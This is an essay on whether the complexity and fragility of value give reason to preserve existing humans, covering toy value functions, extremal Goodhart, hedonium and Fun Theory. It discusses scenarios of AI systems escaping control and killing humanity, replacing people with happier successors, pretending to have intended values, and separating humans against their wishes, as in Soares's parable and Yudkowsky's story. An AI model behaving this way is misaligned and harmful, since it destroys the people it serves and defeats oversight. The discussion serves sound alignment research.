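# Does the complexity of value protect humans, or only humanlike values?

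## What the complexity of value says, and what it leaves open about humans

The complexity of value is the thesis that a few simple rules cannot capture what humans value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed it in essays from 2007 onwards and presented it in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. A related thesis, the fragility of value, is that if something powerful optimises the future for human values with one part missing or altered, that future can be nearly worthless.

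Both theses concern values, not whether any humans will still exist to hold them. The theorists who defend these theses reject a universe packed with simple pleasure, yet they welcome some futures whose inhabitants are no longer human. So does the complexity of value give anyone a reason to preserve the humans who now exist, or only a reason to realise what humans value in whatever beings do it best?

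### Why the description is long

Discussions of the complexity of value usually start with the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, adventure, a good reputation and many others, and ends in "etc." Nobody knows how much the "etc." covers, and contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, call it the tricky part in their entry on the subject.

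Freedom and happiness go together in ordinary life, but neither reduces to the other. Someone might propose dropping freedom from the list because it matters only as a way to make people happier. In *Complexity of value*, an article he last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky tests such proposals by looking for other ways to get the thing that is supposed to matter. An agent with little power might well give people some freedom to make them happier. An agent with enormous power that wanted only happiness would find something more effective, such as a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no use for freedom.

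The technical version of the thesis uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because one line of code can print them, while a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity because no program can be much shorter than the list of tosses. Applied to values, the thesis is that it takes a long program to rank futures as human values would. Yudkowsky thinks Frankena's list will not fit on one page of Python code.

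He illustrates the length with an imagined conversation in which someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after more correction a human in a simulated world. When told that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer contains something the AI could not have worked out from earlier answers, and a description made of many such independent facts cannot be made short.

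Yudkowsky argues that the burden of proof lies with anyone who denies that the facts are independent in this way. Most strings of 1000 bytes have no short description. He says that fewer than 1 in 1024 can be compressed even to 990 bytes, which is true but greatly overstates the share. It is below one in 10^24, because there are roughly 256^10 times as many 1000-byte strings as 990-byte programs. A proposal that all of human value comes down to pleasure, or to some other single principle, therefore starts out very unlikely.

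This is a presumption, not a proof, because human values are not a randomly drawn string, and many things that look complicated turn out to have short descriptions. Yudkowsky concedes that no single demonstration refutes every proposed simplification. The LessWrong entry also allows that someone could coherently believe that only some human values matter morally and that these form a manageable set. Most of what follows does not depend on whether the thesis is true, because the difficulty about humans arises even if it is entirely true.

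### Why a small omission can matter

Something can take a long description without being fragile. A photograph takes millions of numbers to describe, but it is still recognizable if a few thousand of them are lost. According to the fragility thesis, human value is more like a telephone number. In this comparison, which comes from LessWrong, a caller who gets nine of the ten digits right does not reach someone 90% similar to the intended person.

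Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with rough figures. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1000 bytes, an AI that has 950 of them may produce 0% of the possible value, not the 95% one might hope for. The missing bytes might, for instance, have contained the requirement that someone conscious be there to enjoy the happiness. A nearly right goal can fail this badly because a powerful optimiser pushes it to extremes where achieving it no longer achieves the right goal.

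In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky holds that there is more than one value whose omission would ruin everything, but he says expressly that this is not true of every value. One of his examples is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. Humans could genuinely care about some other value whose loss would leave most of the rest intact. Concern for the people who now exist might be such a value, and the definition of fragility doesn't settle whether it is.

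### A warning about the goals of AI

Yudkowsky proposed the thesis as a warning to people who might write an AI's goals. He has in mind a system that, once built, must act well without observing humans further. He already held that intelligence and goals can vary independently (the orthogonality thesis), so a brilliant machine could devote itself to making paperclips. The complexity of value is the further claim that good goals are not short, so even a careful programmer could not simply type them in.

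He thinks training will not easily fill the gap, because moral judgment may not generalize the way factual reasoning does. Factual reasoning has a small core, which is a preference for hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection trained human ancestors on questions such as where to find fruit, and the resulting ability extended to general relativity. If value has no such core, an AI that behaves well on the moral problems in its training may go wrong on a new one, however clever it is.

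The thesis leaves room for indirect solutions. Yudkowsky explains, in a reply to a reader on Arbital's *Complexity of value* page, that he meant to exclude only goals a programmer states outright. A programmer might instead direct the AI towards humans and have it work out what they want. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

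Yudkowsky's warning in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is about the complexity of what an AI would have to want, not about what it can understand. He added a note in May 2024 to correct readers who had confused the two. An AI that accurately predicts human moral judgements is not a counterexample, since it may predict them without caring about them.

In Yudkowsky's formal statement, "value" is a placeholder for whatever properties people want AIs to bring about. He claims that these properties are complex, but we can't infer from their complexity whether they require any particular human being to live.

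### Specifier, bearer and object of concern

Humans can have several roles in a theory of value, and when a reader confuses these roles, the complexity of value thesis seems to imply more for humans than it does.

A human can be a *specifier*, a being whose values determine what counts as a good future, and this is the role that the complexity thesis makes indispensable. Yudkowsky's central claim in *Value is Fragile* is that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system shapes it with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals. But a future could inherit human values after humans are gone. In the same essay, Yudkowsky accepts a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share, and writes that this is how the future looks if things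 go right.

A human may also be a *bearer*, a being in whose life the good things occur. Humans bear much of the value in the world today, but other beings might do so later, such as posthumans or uploads. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities far exceed ours. An upload is a person's mind running on a computer after someone has copied its structure from the brain, though people disagree about whether it is still the same person. The complexity thesis restricts who can be a bearer. If a good life consists in eudaimonia, a flourishing made up of many goods such as discovery, challenge, friendship and freedom, then a creature capable only of pleasure cannot have one. But a posthuman could easily have the abilities that such a life requires.

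Finally, a human may be an *object of concern*: a particular person who matters for their own sake. A bearer of value need not be an object of concern, as the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell shows in *Value Receptacles* (2015). He takes up an old complaint that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most value, treats sentient beings as receptacles for value. In Peter Singer's image, breaking one receptacle does no harm if its contents can go into another without spilling. Chappell observes that most people would not think it a good thing for someone to die in their prime and be replaced by a marginally happier substitute.

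He develops the point with a character called Connie, who has enough antidote for only one of two poison victims. Saving either would do equal good, and she is as indifferent between them as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. Connie is right that the outcomes are equally good, but she ought to feel torn, because each person matters separately, and not just the total to which both contribute.

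Chappell defends utilitarianism and thinks it can answer the complaint. He suggests counting it as bad in itself when death thwarts a person's plans and projects. He also suggests giving each person's interests their own final value, so that nobody is merely a means to the sum. This second repair changes how an agent should feel about a trade between people, but it need not change which trade the agent makes. An agent can value every person separately, regret one person's loss for that person's sake, and still accept the loss when the benefit to others is greater. That regret would do little for people facing an AI with strong goals, who need something in those goals that affects its choice.

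### Two long value functions and a short one

Replacement means that existing humans, or the human line, come to an end and other beings take their place. Its relation to the complexity of value is easiest to see with explicit value functions, which assign a score to every possible future *w*.

For the first rule, let v(i) be the worth of the life of individual i. The measure v can be as long and subtle as anyone likes. It can reward friendship, true belief, novelty and hard-won discovery, and draw a thousand fine distinctions among them. The score of a future is the sum over everyone who lives in it:

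U1(w) = Σ v(i)

The second rule keeps all of this and adds a term. Let s(w) be the number of people alive today who go on living in w, and let λ be the weight of each such survival:

U2(w) = U1(w) + λ · s(w)

Suppose that either eight billion existing people each have a life worth 100, or eight billion successors painlessly replace them and each have a life worth 101. Nothing else differs. The replacement is better by eight billion units under U1, but worse under U2 if λ is greater than 1.

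Making v more complicated does not change the result under U1. The function has a property economists call anonymity, which means that replacing one individual with another whose life is worth the same leaves the total unchanged. Adding a clause to v changes what a life must be like to score well, but anybody's life can still fill that role, so even a million correct lines of v would give no existing human a claim to remain.

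U2 is also complex, and it protects existing people unless replacing them brings a large enough gain. If the successors' lives were worth 1000 each, λ would have to exceed 900 to keep the humans. A superintelligence that could fill galaxies with excellent lives would raise that threshold much further. A tiny weight on existing people is therefore formally a protection, but it gives them almost none in practice unless the function limits how far gains elsewhere can outweigh their loss.

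A utility function can also protect people without singling anyone out. Suppose that v, in the spirit of Chappell's first repair, assigns a lower value to any life that ends with its plans interrupted. Then even U1 penalizes killing people, whoever they are. A large enough gain still outweighs the penalty, and the penalty does not apply if people finish what they set out to do, have no children and leave the world to something else. The term in U2 has the same gap, because it covers people alive now but not their descendants. Anyone who wanted the human line to continue would have to add another term.

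A third rule drops v altogether:

U3(w) = s(w)

In words, the rule is to keep everyone who is alive now from dying. It is short, and it protects existing people more firmly than U2 does because it includes nothing to trade them against. But it would be a terrible goal to give an AI, because keeping eight billion people unconscious in tanks forever would satisfy it perfectly.

The survival rule, U3, may not be short, because the word "living" hides a lot of detail. Yudkowsky's essay on wishes describes a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who owns a device that makes specified outcomes happen. He specifies that she should get as far as possible from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He wanted her to live, but when he tries to spell that out, he has to consider her health, her state of mind, and whether a frozen head is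 a person. U2 contains the same survival term, with the same hidden detail, plus all of v. U3 is therefore shorter than U2 by roughly the length of v, and leaving v out loses none of the protection against death.

Whether values protect existing people thus depends on the content of those values, and complexity is neither necessary nor sufficient. U1 is highly complex but gives existing people no standing, while U3 keeps them alive but with almost none of what people value.

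The fragility of value does not support the inference either, because the need to get human values exactly right favours whichever function is correct. If humans really value U2, an AI that maximises U1 has left out a part, and people alive today would die as a result. Yet the resulting future might still be very good by U2's measure, full of worthwhile lives, so the omission need not ruin everything. If humans really value U1, adding the survival term is the mistake, and an AI that protected existing people at the expense of better lives would have the wrong values.

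### Values held by humans and values about humans

Part of the trouble is that "human values" can mean either the values humans hold or values concerned with humans, such as their survival, welfare and rights. Environmental philosophers had to separate these senses long before the argument about AI. Bernard Williams (1995), in *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?*, distinguishes between whose questions we are asking about conservation and whose interests the answers will mention. Humans must ask these questions and answer them by values they can live with, but the answers need not favour humans. He concludes that even the decision to look beyond human interests "must itself be a human refusal" of a human-centred view.

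Human values can be about things other than humans. J. Baird Callicott, in *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995), tells the story of Edwin Pister, a Californian fishery biologist who fought as far as the United States Supreme Court, and won, to save the Devil's Hole pupfish from groundwater pumping. Colleagues kept asking him what good the fish was. For years he looked for a use it might have, and then he found a better reply: "What good are you?" Callicott holds that nothing would be valuable without valuers, but that humans can still value other things for their own sakes, as Pister valued the pupfish.

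Yudkowsky uses the phrase mainly to mean values that humans hold. In *Value is Fragile* he tells readers who consider themselves cosmopolitan that their welcome for alien minds is a product of human history and exists in human brains, just like the preferences they dismiss as provincial. If the values in those brains lose their influence, nothing else will bring about the wonderful alien civilisation that the cosmopolitans look forward to. This is a strong argument for keeping humans as specifiers, but it doesn't show that the civilisation must have humans in it.

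Very many of the values humans hold are about humans. Frankena's list begins with life and includes love and friendship, and its wording allows two readings. These may be kinds of good that any suitable being might enjoy, in which case they belong in v. But people who love someone do not ordinarily want a slightly better substitute, so the list may already refer indirectly to the particular people whom the holders of these values love.

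So the question is whether human values, as Yudkowsky and those who share his view describe them, contain a term like the one that separates U2 from U1, how much weight it has, and whether it would survive reflection. People who think harder and learn more give up some of their attachments, such as a preference for their own tribe, and hold others more firmly. An AI that followed humanity's considered values would protect existing people for their own sake only if humanity's attachment to them survived that reflection.

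## A universe filled with simple pleasure

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much simple pleasure as possible. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay on whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. The ambition to maximize pleasure is much older. In 1881 the economist F. Y. Edgeworth imagined a social science based, like celestial mechanics, on a single maximum principle, with pleasure in the place of energy.

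Yudkowsky and those who share his view reject a universe of hedonium. Making one would very probably kill everyone alive, so their reasons for rejecting it are a good place to look for something in human values that protects existing people.

### Why a hedonist would build it

Hedonistic total utilitarianism holds that only pleasure makes a life go well, only suffering makes it go badly, and the right act is the one that leads to the largest sum of pleasure minus suffering, whoever feels it. With powerful enough technology, this view leads quickly to hedonium. The matter and energy within reach are finite, so the sum depends on how much pleasure each kilogram yields, and a human brain yields little because it spends much of its energy on seeing, moving, remembering and talking.

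*Hedonium*, a collection of quotations, includes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what an AI with the goal of maximising pleasure might do. It could simulate only the reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception and language. It could also look up the results of common computations rather than run them again, and let many minds share most of their machinery. If, for illustration, the energy for one happy human could run a thousand of these minds, each just as happy, then using it for the human would give up 99.9% of the available good. Once the AI has found the best arrangement for one kilogram of matter, it can do no better than to repeat it with the next. The AI Alignment Forum notes in its entry on utilitronium, the general name for matter optimised for some utility function, that no uniform arrangement would be best for more complex values.

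Bostrom describes what this means for humans in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". A hedonist counts those deaths as bad only because they end some pleasure, and hedonium produces far more pleasure than they end. The hedonist's rule has the same form as U1, the sum over everyone who lives, but v counts only pleasure.

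### Minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky's case against such a future starts with minds much more humanlike than hedonium. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines keeping nearly all of human value and removing one part at a time. His first example is a mind without boredom, which replays one excellent experience forever. That mind would value the billionth replay as much as the first, but a human observer would say that almost all of the good was over after the first.

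The next mind has the feelings that humans most enjoy, but the feelings need not be about anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, though it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky compares it to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its user any experience they like while they float in a tank. This mind need not feel bored, because it can feel that its experiences are new when they aren't.

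Yudkowsky also considers the reverse case, in which an optimiser might make real discoveries, one after another, with nobody there to enjoy them. He is less sure of this case, since he does not know whether anything could make such discoveries without having experiences, but he thinks that a universe without witnesses "might as well not be".

Hedonium has the first two defects. It repeats one moment, and the pleasure in that moment is not about anything. It avoids the third if its makers have understood consciousness correctly, which is a lot to assume. Bostrom's AI takes only those shortcuts that preserve pleasure as the AI defines it. If the definition is slightly off, the universe could end up containing no pleasure, and the project would fail by the hedonist's own standard.

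### Where boredom comes from

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not consider endless replay pointless, because it would judge the replay by its own goals and find nothing wrong with it. But perhaps every intelligent agent has to dislike repetition, because an agent that never tries anything new never improves.

His longer answer is in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He grants that any agent must divide its effort between exploring for better methods and exploiting the best one found so far. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, with a thousand years ahead of it, will spend a year on research that raises output by 1%, because it gives up one year's production and gains about ten. Once another year of research would raise output by only one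 part in a million, the gain is less than half a day's production, so the AI stops researching and makes paperclips by the same method for the rest of the time.

Humans are different because evolution turned a useful policy, seeking novelty, into something they want for its own sake. Yudkowsky compares this to sex, which people enjoy even when they use birth control. He thinks humans want a steady supply of novelty at a middle level. They don't need new ways to breathe and shouldn't tire of learning from evidence, but they get bored of replaying the same level of the same video game. Aliens without this trait might play their best game forever and leave the search for a better one to unconscious machines, or might "collapse themselves into orgasmium" (another word for hedonium).

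Readers of the essay questioned whether Yudkowsky had described human boredom or just his own. One pointed to people who play Mario Kart thousands of times and love it. Another observed that the appetite for strawberries comes back after six months. These are fair objections to the specific kind of boredom Yudkowsky describes, and they suggest that a future with much less novelty than he would like could still be good. But they give little support to the case for hedonium, because even a devoted player drives a slightly different race each time.

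The title of Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the longer version of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, states a necessary condition. He recommends that an AI learn human values in detail, inherit them, and use them as the basis for further reflection. This strategy needs humans only to specify those values.

### Extremal Goodhart

Examples like these persuade some people but not others. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks for a more formal argument that value is fragile, and the closest he has seen is extremal Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once somebody aims at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind the law. In the extremal kind, a measure is correlated with the real goal in ordinary cases, but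 strong optimisation reaches cases outside that range, where the two may be unrelated. This problem may not show up under weak optimisation.

Carlsmith puts the argument roughly as follows. Two utility functions can be similar enough to agree about the options people ordinarily meet, but disagree across the far larger space that a powerful optimiser searches. The future that scores highest on the slightly wrong function is then random by the standard of the right one, and a random arrangement of matter is worth about nothing.

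*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) has a model that illustrates this with numbers. A human cares about four things, and a robot's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited so that the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, which means each further unit of a good uses more resources than the last. The paper's example is a content feed with four aims, including advertising revenue and community well-being. The arithmetic is the same if the goods are pleasure, discovery, friendship and freedom, and the robot's goal is pleasure. Each row below uses all the available resources.

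| Pleasure | Discovery | Friendship | Freedom | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 18 | 175 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 625 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 81 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

While pleasure rises from 1 to 5, life gets better on either score, and an observer would reasonably conclude that pleasure is a good guide. After that, life gets worse. The last step adds one unit of pleasure and removes seven units of the other goods, and the robot takes it because its goal does not include them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every good that its goal omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could give up a little more of an omitted good and gain something its goal includes.

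How bad the final state is depends on how the goods combine. If their values add up, as in the content feed, the last row is still worth half as much as the best one. If their values multiply, so that each good is worthless without the others, the last row is worth nothing. Yudkowsky's claim that a "single blow" can shatter all value requires something like multiplication. That is plausible for consciousness, because a discovery that nobody experiences may well have no value. It is less plausible for boredom, since the first run of the perfect moment was presumably worth having.

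Other researchers model the problem as measurement error. The measured score M is the true value G plus an error ξ, so the futures with the highest M may be there because G is large or because ξ is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage is slight if the errors follow a bell curve. If huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, pushing M higher can make G fall. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), more optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which G keeps improving even after M stops being correlated with it. Optimising M therefore need not be disastrous for G, and a lot depends on what the errors of a real AI would be like.

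Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove the result most favourable to Yudkowsky in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues almost any fixed goal about outcomes will bring about a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. The catastrophe results from the agent's competence, since an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world. But Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where nearly all outcomes are worth close to nothing, so their proof assumes a good part of what Yudkowsky wants to establish.

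### Missing parts and small errors

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that Yudkowsky's examples all leave out one component of value entirely, so they tell us little about smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces would count as fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace suspects that in 2009 people expected to write down an AI's values by hand, and that they kept the conclusion that value is fragile after machine learning had changed which errors were likely.

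The four-goods model partly supports her view. Suppose the robot's goal is the sum of all four goods, but it overrates pleasure by 10%. It then settles on about 5.36 units of pleasure and 4.87 of each of the others. The sum is 19.98, where the best possible is 20, and the product is 621, where the best is 625. But small errors do little damage in this model because each additional unit of a good uses more of the budget than the last. If the robot could exchange the goods at a fixed one-to-one rate, the same 10% error would lead it to put the whole budget into pleasure, and if the goods are worthless without each other, all value would be lost.

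Grace also allows for a worse possibility, that training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values and whose real values could be almost anything. Her objection counts against the idea that near misses are generally fatal, but not against the claim that hedonium would be a terrible loss, because an AI devoted to pleasure alone would leave out something essential to human values.

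Some people would not consider a universe filled with simple pleasure a loss. Carlsmith says that a decent number of humans, including friends of his, endorse value systems that allow endless repetition of the best thing or a life in an experience machine. If they would still endorse them after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they are in effect paperclip maximisers, and humans might threaten one another's values as an AI would. Carlsmith is not a fan of experience machines, but he would much rather have them than paperclips. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky asked whether "orgasmium gloop" could be the greatest fulfilment of humanity's potential, and a reader asked why the answer shouldn't simply be yes.

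Extremal Goodhart doesn't answer that reader, because it shows what happens when an optimiser has the wrong goal, and the reader thinks pleasure is the right one. Yudkowsky could predict that such readers would change their minds if they thought longer. Carlsmith replies that this convergence in human values would be convenient, but that nobody has yet given much reason to expect it.

### Puppet shows without an audience

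In 2023, Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a parable against the idea that if a simple goal leads to a dull universe, a complicated goal would lead to an interesting one. It appears in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky.

An engineer in the parable doubts that an AI's values will be simple, and he is glad because he values complexity. At that moment the AI escapes. It burns every human for fuel, along with the children of alien civilisations, and fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human shapes act out whatever its training happened to instil. The puppets never say the same thing twice. Nobody is watching, and the AI, which never had feelings, took itself apart long ago.

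The engineer has mixed up valuing complexity with having complex values. The goal of complexity for its own sake can be described briefly, and a long enough record of coin tosses would satisfy it. Complex values need a long description, even though they may call for quite simple things, such as a quiet afternoon with a friend. It is also not enough for the AI's own values to be complex because, as Carlsmith notes, the space of complex value systems is gigantic and human values take up very little of it.

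### The people who were there before

In Soares's parable, the AI kills everyone and then builds a universe that nobody enjoys. The lesson about complexity depends only on the second disaster. If the puppets had an audience of explorers and friends with long lives ahead of them, the engineer would get a future that was both complex and good, but the children would still have burned.

One can repair hedonium in the same way. If the new minds dislike repetition, they will stop replaying one moment. If their feelings come from real discoveries and real friends, they are no longer in an experience machine. They were already conscious. Each repair answers one of Yudkowsky's objections without bringing back any humans. In the notation used earlier, the repairs change v, the worth of a life, but not λ · s(w), the term for people alive today who go on living. None of the objections in *Value is Fragile*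 would apply to successors whose lives lacked nothing.

Making a moral theory richer does not ensure that it protects humans. Knutsson (2019) argues in *The world destruction argument* that traditional utilitarianism permits replacing everyone, as U1 does, and that a pluralist theory is open to a similar charge. Suppose that beauty has value as well as well-being, and that courage is a virtue. Someone who could replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one, without any failure of courage, apparently ought to do so. Utilitarians often reply to such cases that killing is unlikely to be the best act in real life, but that is much less reassuring about an AI that could turn whole galaxies into happy minds.

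An error that is small in terms of value can also be fatal to the people who might be replaced. Take again the eight billion humans whose lives are worth 100 each and the successors whose lives would be worth 101. Suppose humans give each existing person's survival a weight of 1.05, and an AI has learned everything correctly except that it uses 0.95. Keeping a person then scores 101.05 by the human standard, which beats 101, but only 100.95 by the AI's, so the AI replaces everyone. Every human dies, but by the correct human values the future has lost only about one part in two thousand of its value, so Grace would be right that the error was no disaster for value.

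Sympathy, which Yudkowsky ranks with boredom and consciousness, might not be enough to protect existing people. It would give an optimiser some reason to spare them, but the optimiser could also sympathise with their possible successors, who would be far more numerous.

Bostrom does object to the deaths themselves. He would be inclined to reserve the Milky Way for humans and their posthuman descendants and fill the other hundred billion galaxies with hedonium, which would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the pleasure. Häggström shares this preference but doubts that it fits with taking morality seriously if morality is hedonistic, since the choice about our own galaxy might still be between 10^24 thriving beings and 10^45 happier ones. Bostrom admits that if morality is hedonistic, his preference does not always put morality first. Humans survive under his proposal because he gives weight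 to their survival, without finding any fault in hedonium.

On the If Anyone Builds It page, Soares and Yudkowsky call the destruction of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They list this separately from their fears that an AI would not be conscious or would fill the galaxies with nothing of value. They could hold this view of humanity's destruction even if human values were simple.

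## The posthuman and uploaded future that Fun Theory welcomes

Yudkowsky also describes a future he would like in Fun Theory, a series of essays from December 2008 and January 2009. He asks what would make a very long life worth living once technology has removed most of today's limits on people. According to the Alignment Forum's *Fun Theory* page, the series is part of the complexity of value thesis. It is also the constructive side of his case against hedonium, because in it he tries to work out what good things a better universe would contain and whether its inhabitants would ever run out of them.

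The people in this future start out human and become posthuman as they live for thousands of years and keep getting smarter. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* describes one danger, that their enhanced minds will exhaust every challenge and leave them extremely bored, and discusses ways to keep their curiosity intact. Yudkowsky argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that even a successful future would be unfamiliar, and would shock people from this century if they arrived in it without time to adapt.

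### Laws for any being and laws for a continuing one

Yudkowsky condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for imagining a world where people might want to live. Some of the laws describe goods that any suitable being could have at any time, while others make sense only if the same person continues to exist for some time.

| Law | In brief | Could a series of short-lived people satisfy it? |
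|---|---|---|
| High Challenge | Worthwhile difficulty in place of drudgery | Yes |
| Complex Novelty | New experiences that teach something | Yes |
| Sensual Experience | A world that engages senses, body and brain | Yes |
| Joy in Discovery | Finding things out without being told the answer | Yes |
| Continuous Improvement | Each individual's life gets better over time | No |
| Living By Your Own Strength | People do things for themselves and grow stronger | Only the first half |
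| Emotional Involvement | Events have lasting consequences and form a life story | No |
| Free to Optimize | People plan and steer their own futures | No |

The first four laws do not require humans. The law on sensual experience can be met either by a world that resembles the ancestral savanna or by new brains and bodies that suit a different kind of challenge. These laws also do not require anyone to live very long. Because everything is new to a newborn, it is easier to supply novelty to a stream of newcomers than to one old person.

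The other laws rule out that shortcut. Suppose in one history a single person lives for 300 years, with a quality of life of 10 in the first century, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. In another history, three people live for a century each, at 10, 20 and 30. The total and the trend are the same, but the first history is better under Continuous Improvement because in the second nobody's own life improves.

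But it favours the first history whoever the 300-year-old is. An AI could kill everyone alive today and start new people on 300-year lives that get better all the way through, and each of those lives would satisfy the law. The new people could also grow stronger, have life stories and steer their own futures. All of these goods can count towards v, the worth of a life, if v scores whole lives rather than separate moments, so under U1 a good enough successor can still make up for the loss.

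Continuous improvement would protect an ancient posthuman from being replaced much better than it would protect anyone alive today. In *Continuous Improvement* Yudkowsky considers lives that get 2% better every year. After 350 years such a life is about a thousand times as good as it was at the start, so a newcomer who had to start from the bottom would be a poor substitute for someone that old. But people alive today are at the bottom themselves, and if newcomers could start at the top, even the posthuman would not be protected.

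The same essay contains a calculation about resources that gives a reason to care about people alive today. If fun grows no faster than the cube of brain size, increasing fun by 2% a year requires a brain ten times larger every 350 years. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so this can go on for roughly 28,000 years. New people would divide up the finite resources here, and Yudkowsky suspects the universe is big enough to contain plenty of other people elsewhere, so he concludes it might be better not to create so many new ones.

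That is a reason to keep the population small. People who already exist are the obvious candidates to make it up, but eight billion replacements would use no more resources than the people they replaced. Yudkowsky also notes that if minds must grow exponentially, cutting the population by a factor of ten gives each person only another 350 years.

### Concern for the living

He is much more direct about existing people in *Amputation of Destiny*. The essay is about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, where beautiful, healthy humans live for about four hundred years among vastly more intelligent machines called Minds. Yudkowsky complains that the Minds have taken over the story. They could do almost everything the humans do better and almost instantly, and for some reason the humans never grow into Minds themselves.

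He would rather begin with a superintelligence that has no experiences and is not a person. He argues in *Nonsentient Optimizers*, an earlier essay in the series, that such a system is possible. It would leave existing humans to grow up at a comfortable rate and eventually decide what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it. New people might then start life as powerful Minds, or have emotions that make them content to live beside greater Minds.

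An imaginary critic in the essay accuses Yudkowsky of caring too much about the "six billion squishy things" who, out of all space and time, happen to be alive now. He accepts the description and replies that the past already contains enough sacrifice and that he wants the future to go on as it begins, "with concern for the living". He is clearly treating existing humans as objects of concern, which in the notation used earlier means adding a term like λ · s(w), a weight on the survival of people alive today.

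He does not say how large λ is, and some of his reasons are not about survival. He says that he will not create a sentient superintelligence "on my own authority" if its existence might mean that humanity has handed the future over to it. He also doesn't want to give anyone reason to think that a different inventor would produce a better future. Both are reasons for one inventor not to decide for everyone, and they would no longer apply if humanity as a whole chose to hand over to something else. He later said that he would trade humanity for good successors.

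Elsewhere in the series, Yudkowsky worries that a sentient superintelligence might be a trillion times the size of a human mind, and that this alone could make it matter more than the whole human species. He advises against creating such a being before anyone understands the implications, because nobody can undo the creation of a person. If he gave existing people unlimited moral weight, he would not need to worry that a new being could outweigh them.

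One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* objected to the plan because, among billions of people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow the rest just as a machine would. Another reader hoped that humans could remain useful through trade, since both sides can gain from trade even when one is worse at everything. The reply was that humans are made of matter that could be used to build more Minds. If a Mind can make 1000 widgets or 2000 gadgets a year and a human can make one of either, then two Minds can produce 1000 widgets and 2000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human can produce 501 widgets and 1000 gadgets. Usefulness therefore gives humans little security, and they would have to rely on somebody caring about them.

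The problem also affects leisure. *David Udell's Shortform* summarises the premise of Nick Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* as a world where nobody would study for fun because a benevolent machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads. Yudkowsky's answer is to ask what the inhabitants could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand how to build. This makes their lives better by his standards, but new inhabitants could follow the advice equally well.

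### A wife and her replacement

*Failed Utopia #4-2*, Yudkowsky's short story of 21 January 2009, is about losing a particular person. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell with a younger body and his missing fingertip restored. The most beautiful woman he has ever met is with him. A withered figure appears and tells him it is an AI whose programmer wished for people to be happy. The programmer added 107 precautions and made sure the AI would never want to lie or to tamper with human minds.

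The AI found that men and women can make each other somewhat happy, but not as happy as partners designed for them could. So it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women to a distant place of their own, and has made companions for both. Stephen's wife Helen and their daughter Lisa are well and will have long, happy lives, but he will not see them for a long time. The AI expects everyone to be much happier within about a week.

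Stephen objects, but the AI has already predicted everything he could say. It knows that humans would not have wanted this, but its goals give it no reason to care. As one precaution, it must die once ninety percent of humans have asked it to. This happens within minutes, but the changes to the world remain. Stephen walks out under the Martian sky, whispers Helen's name and vomits.

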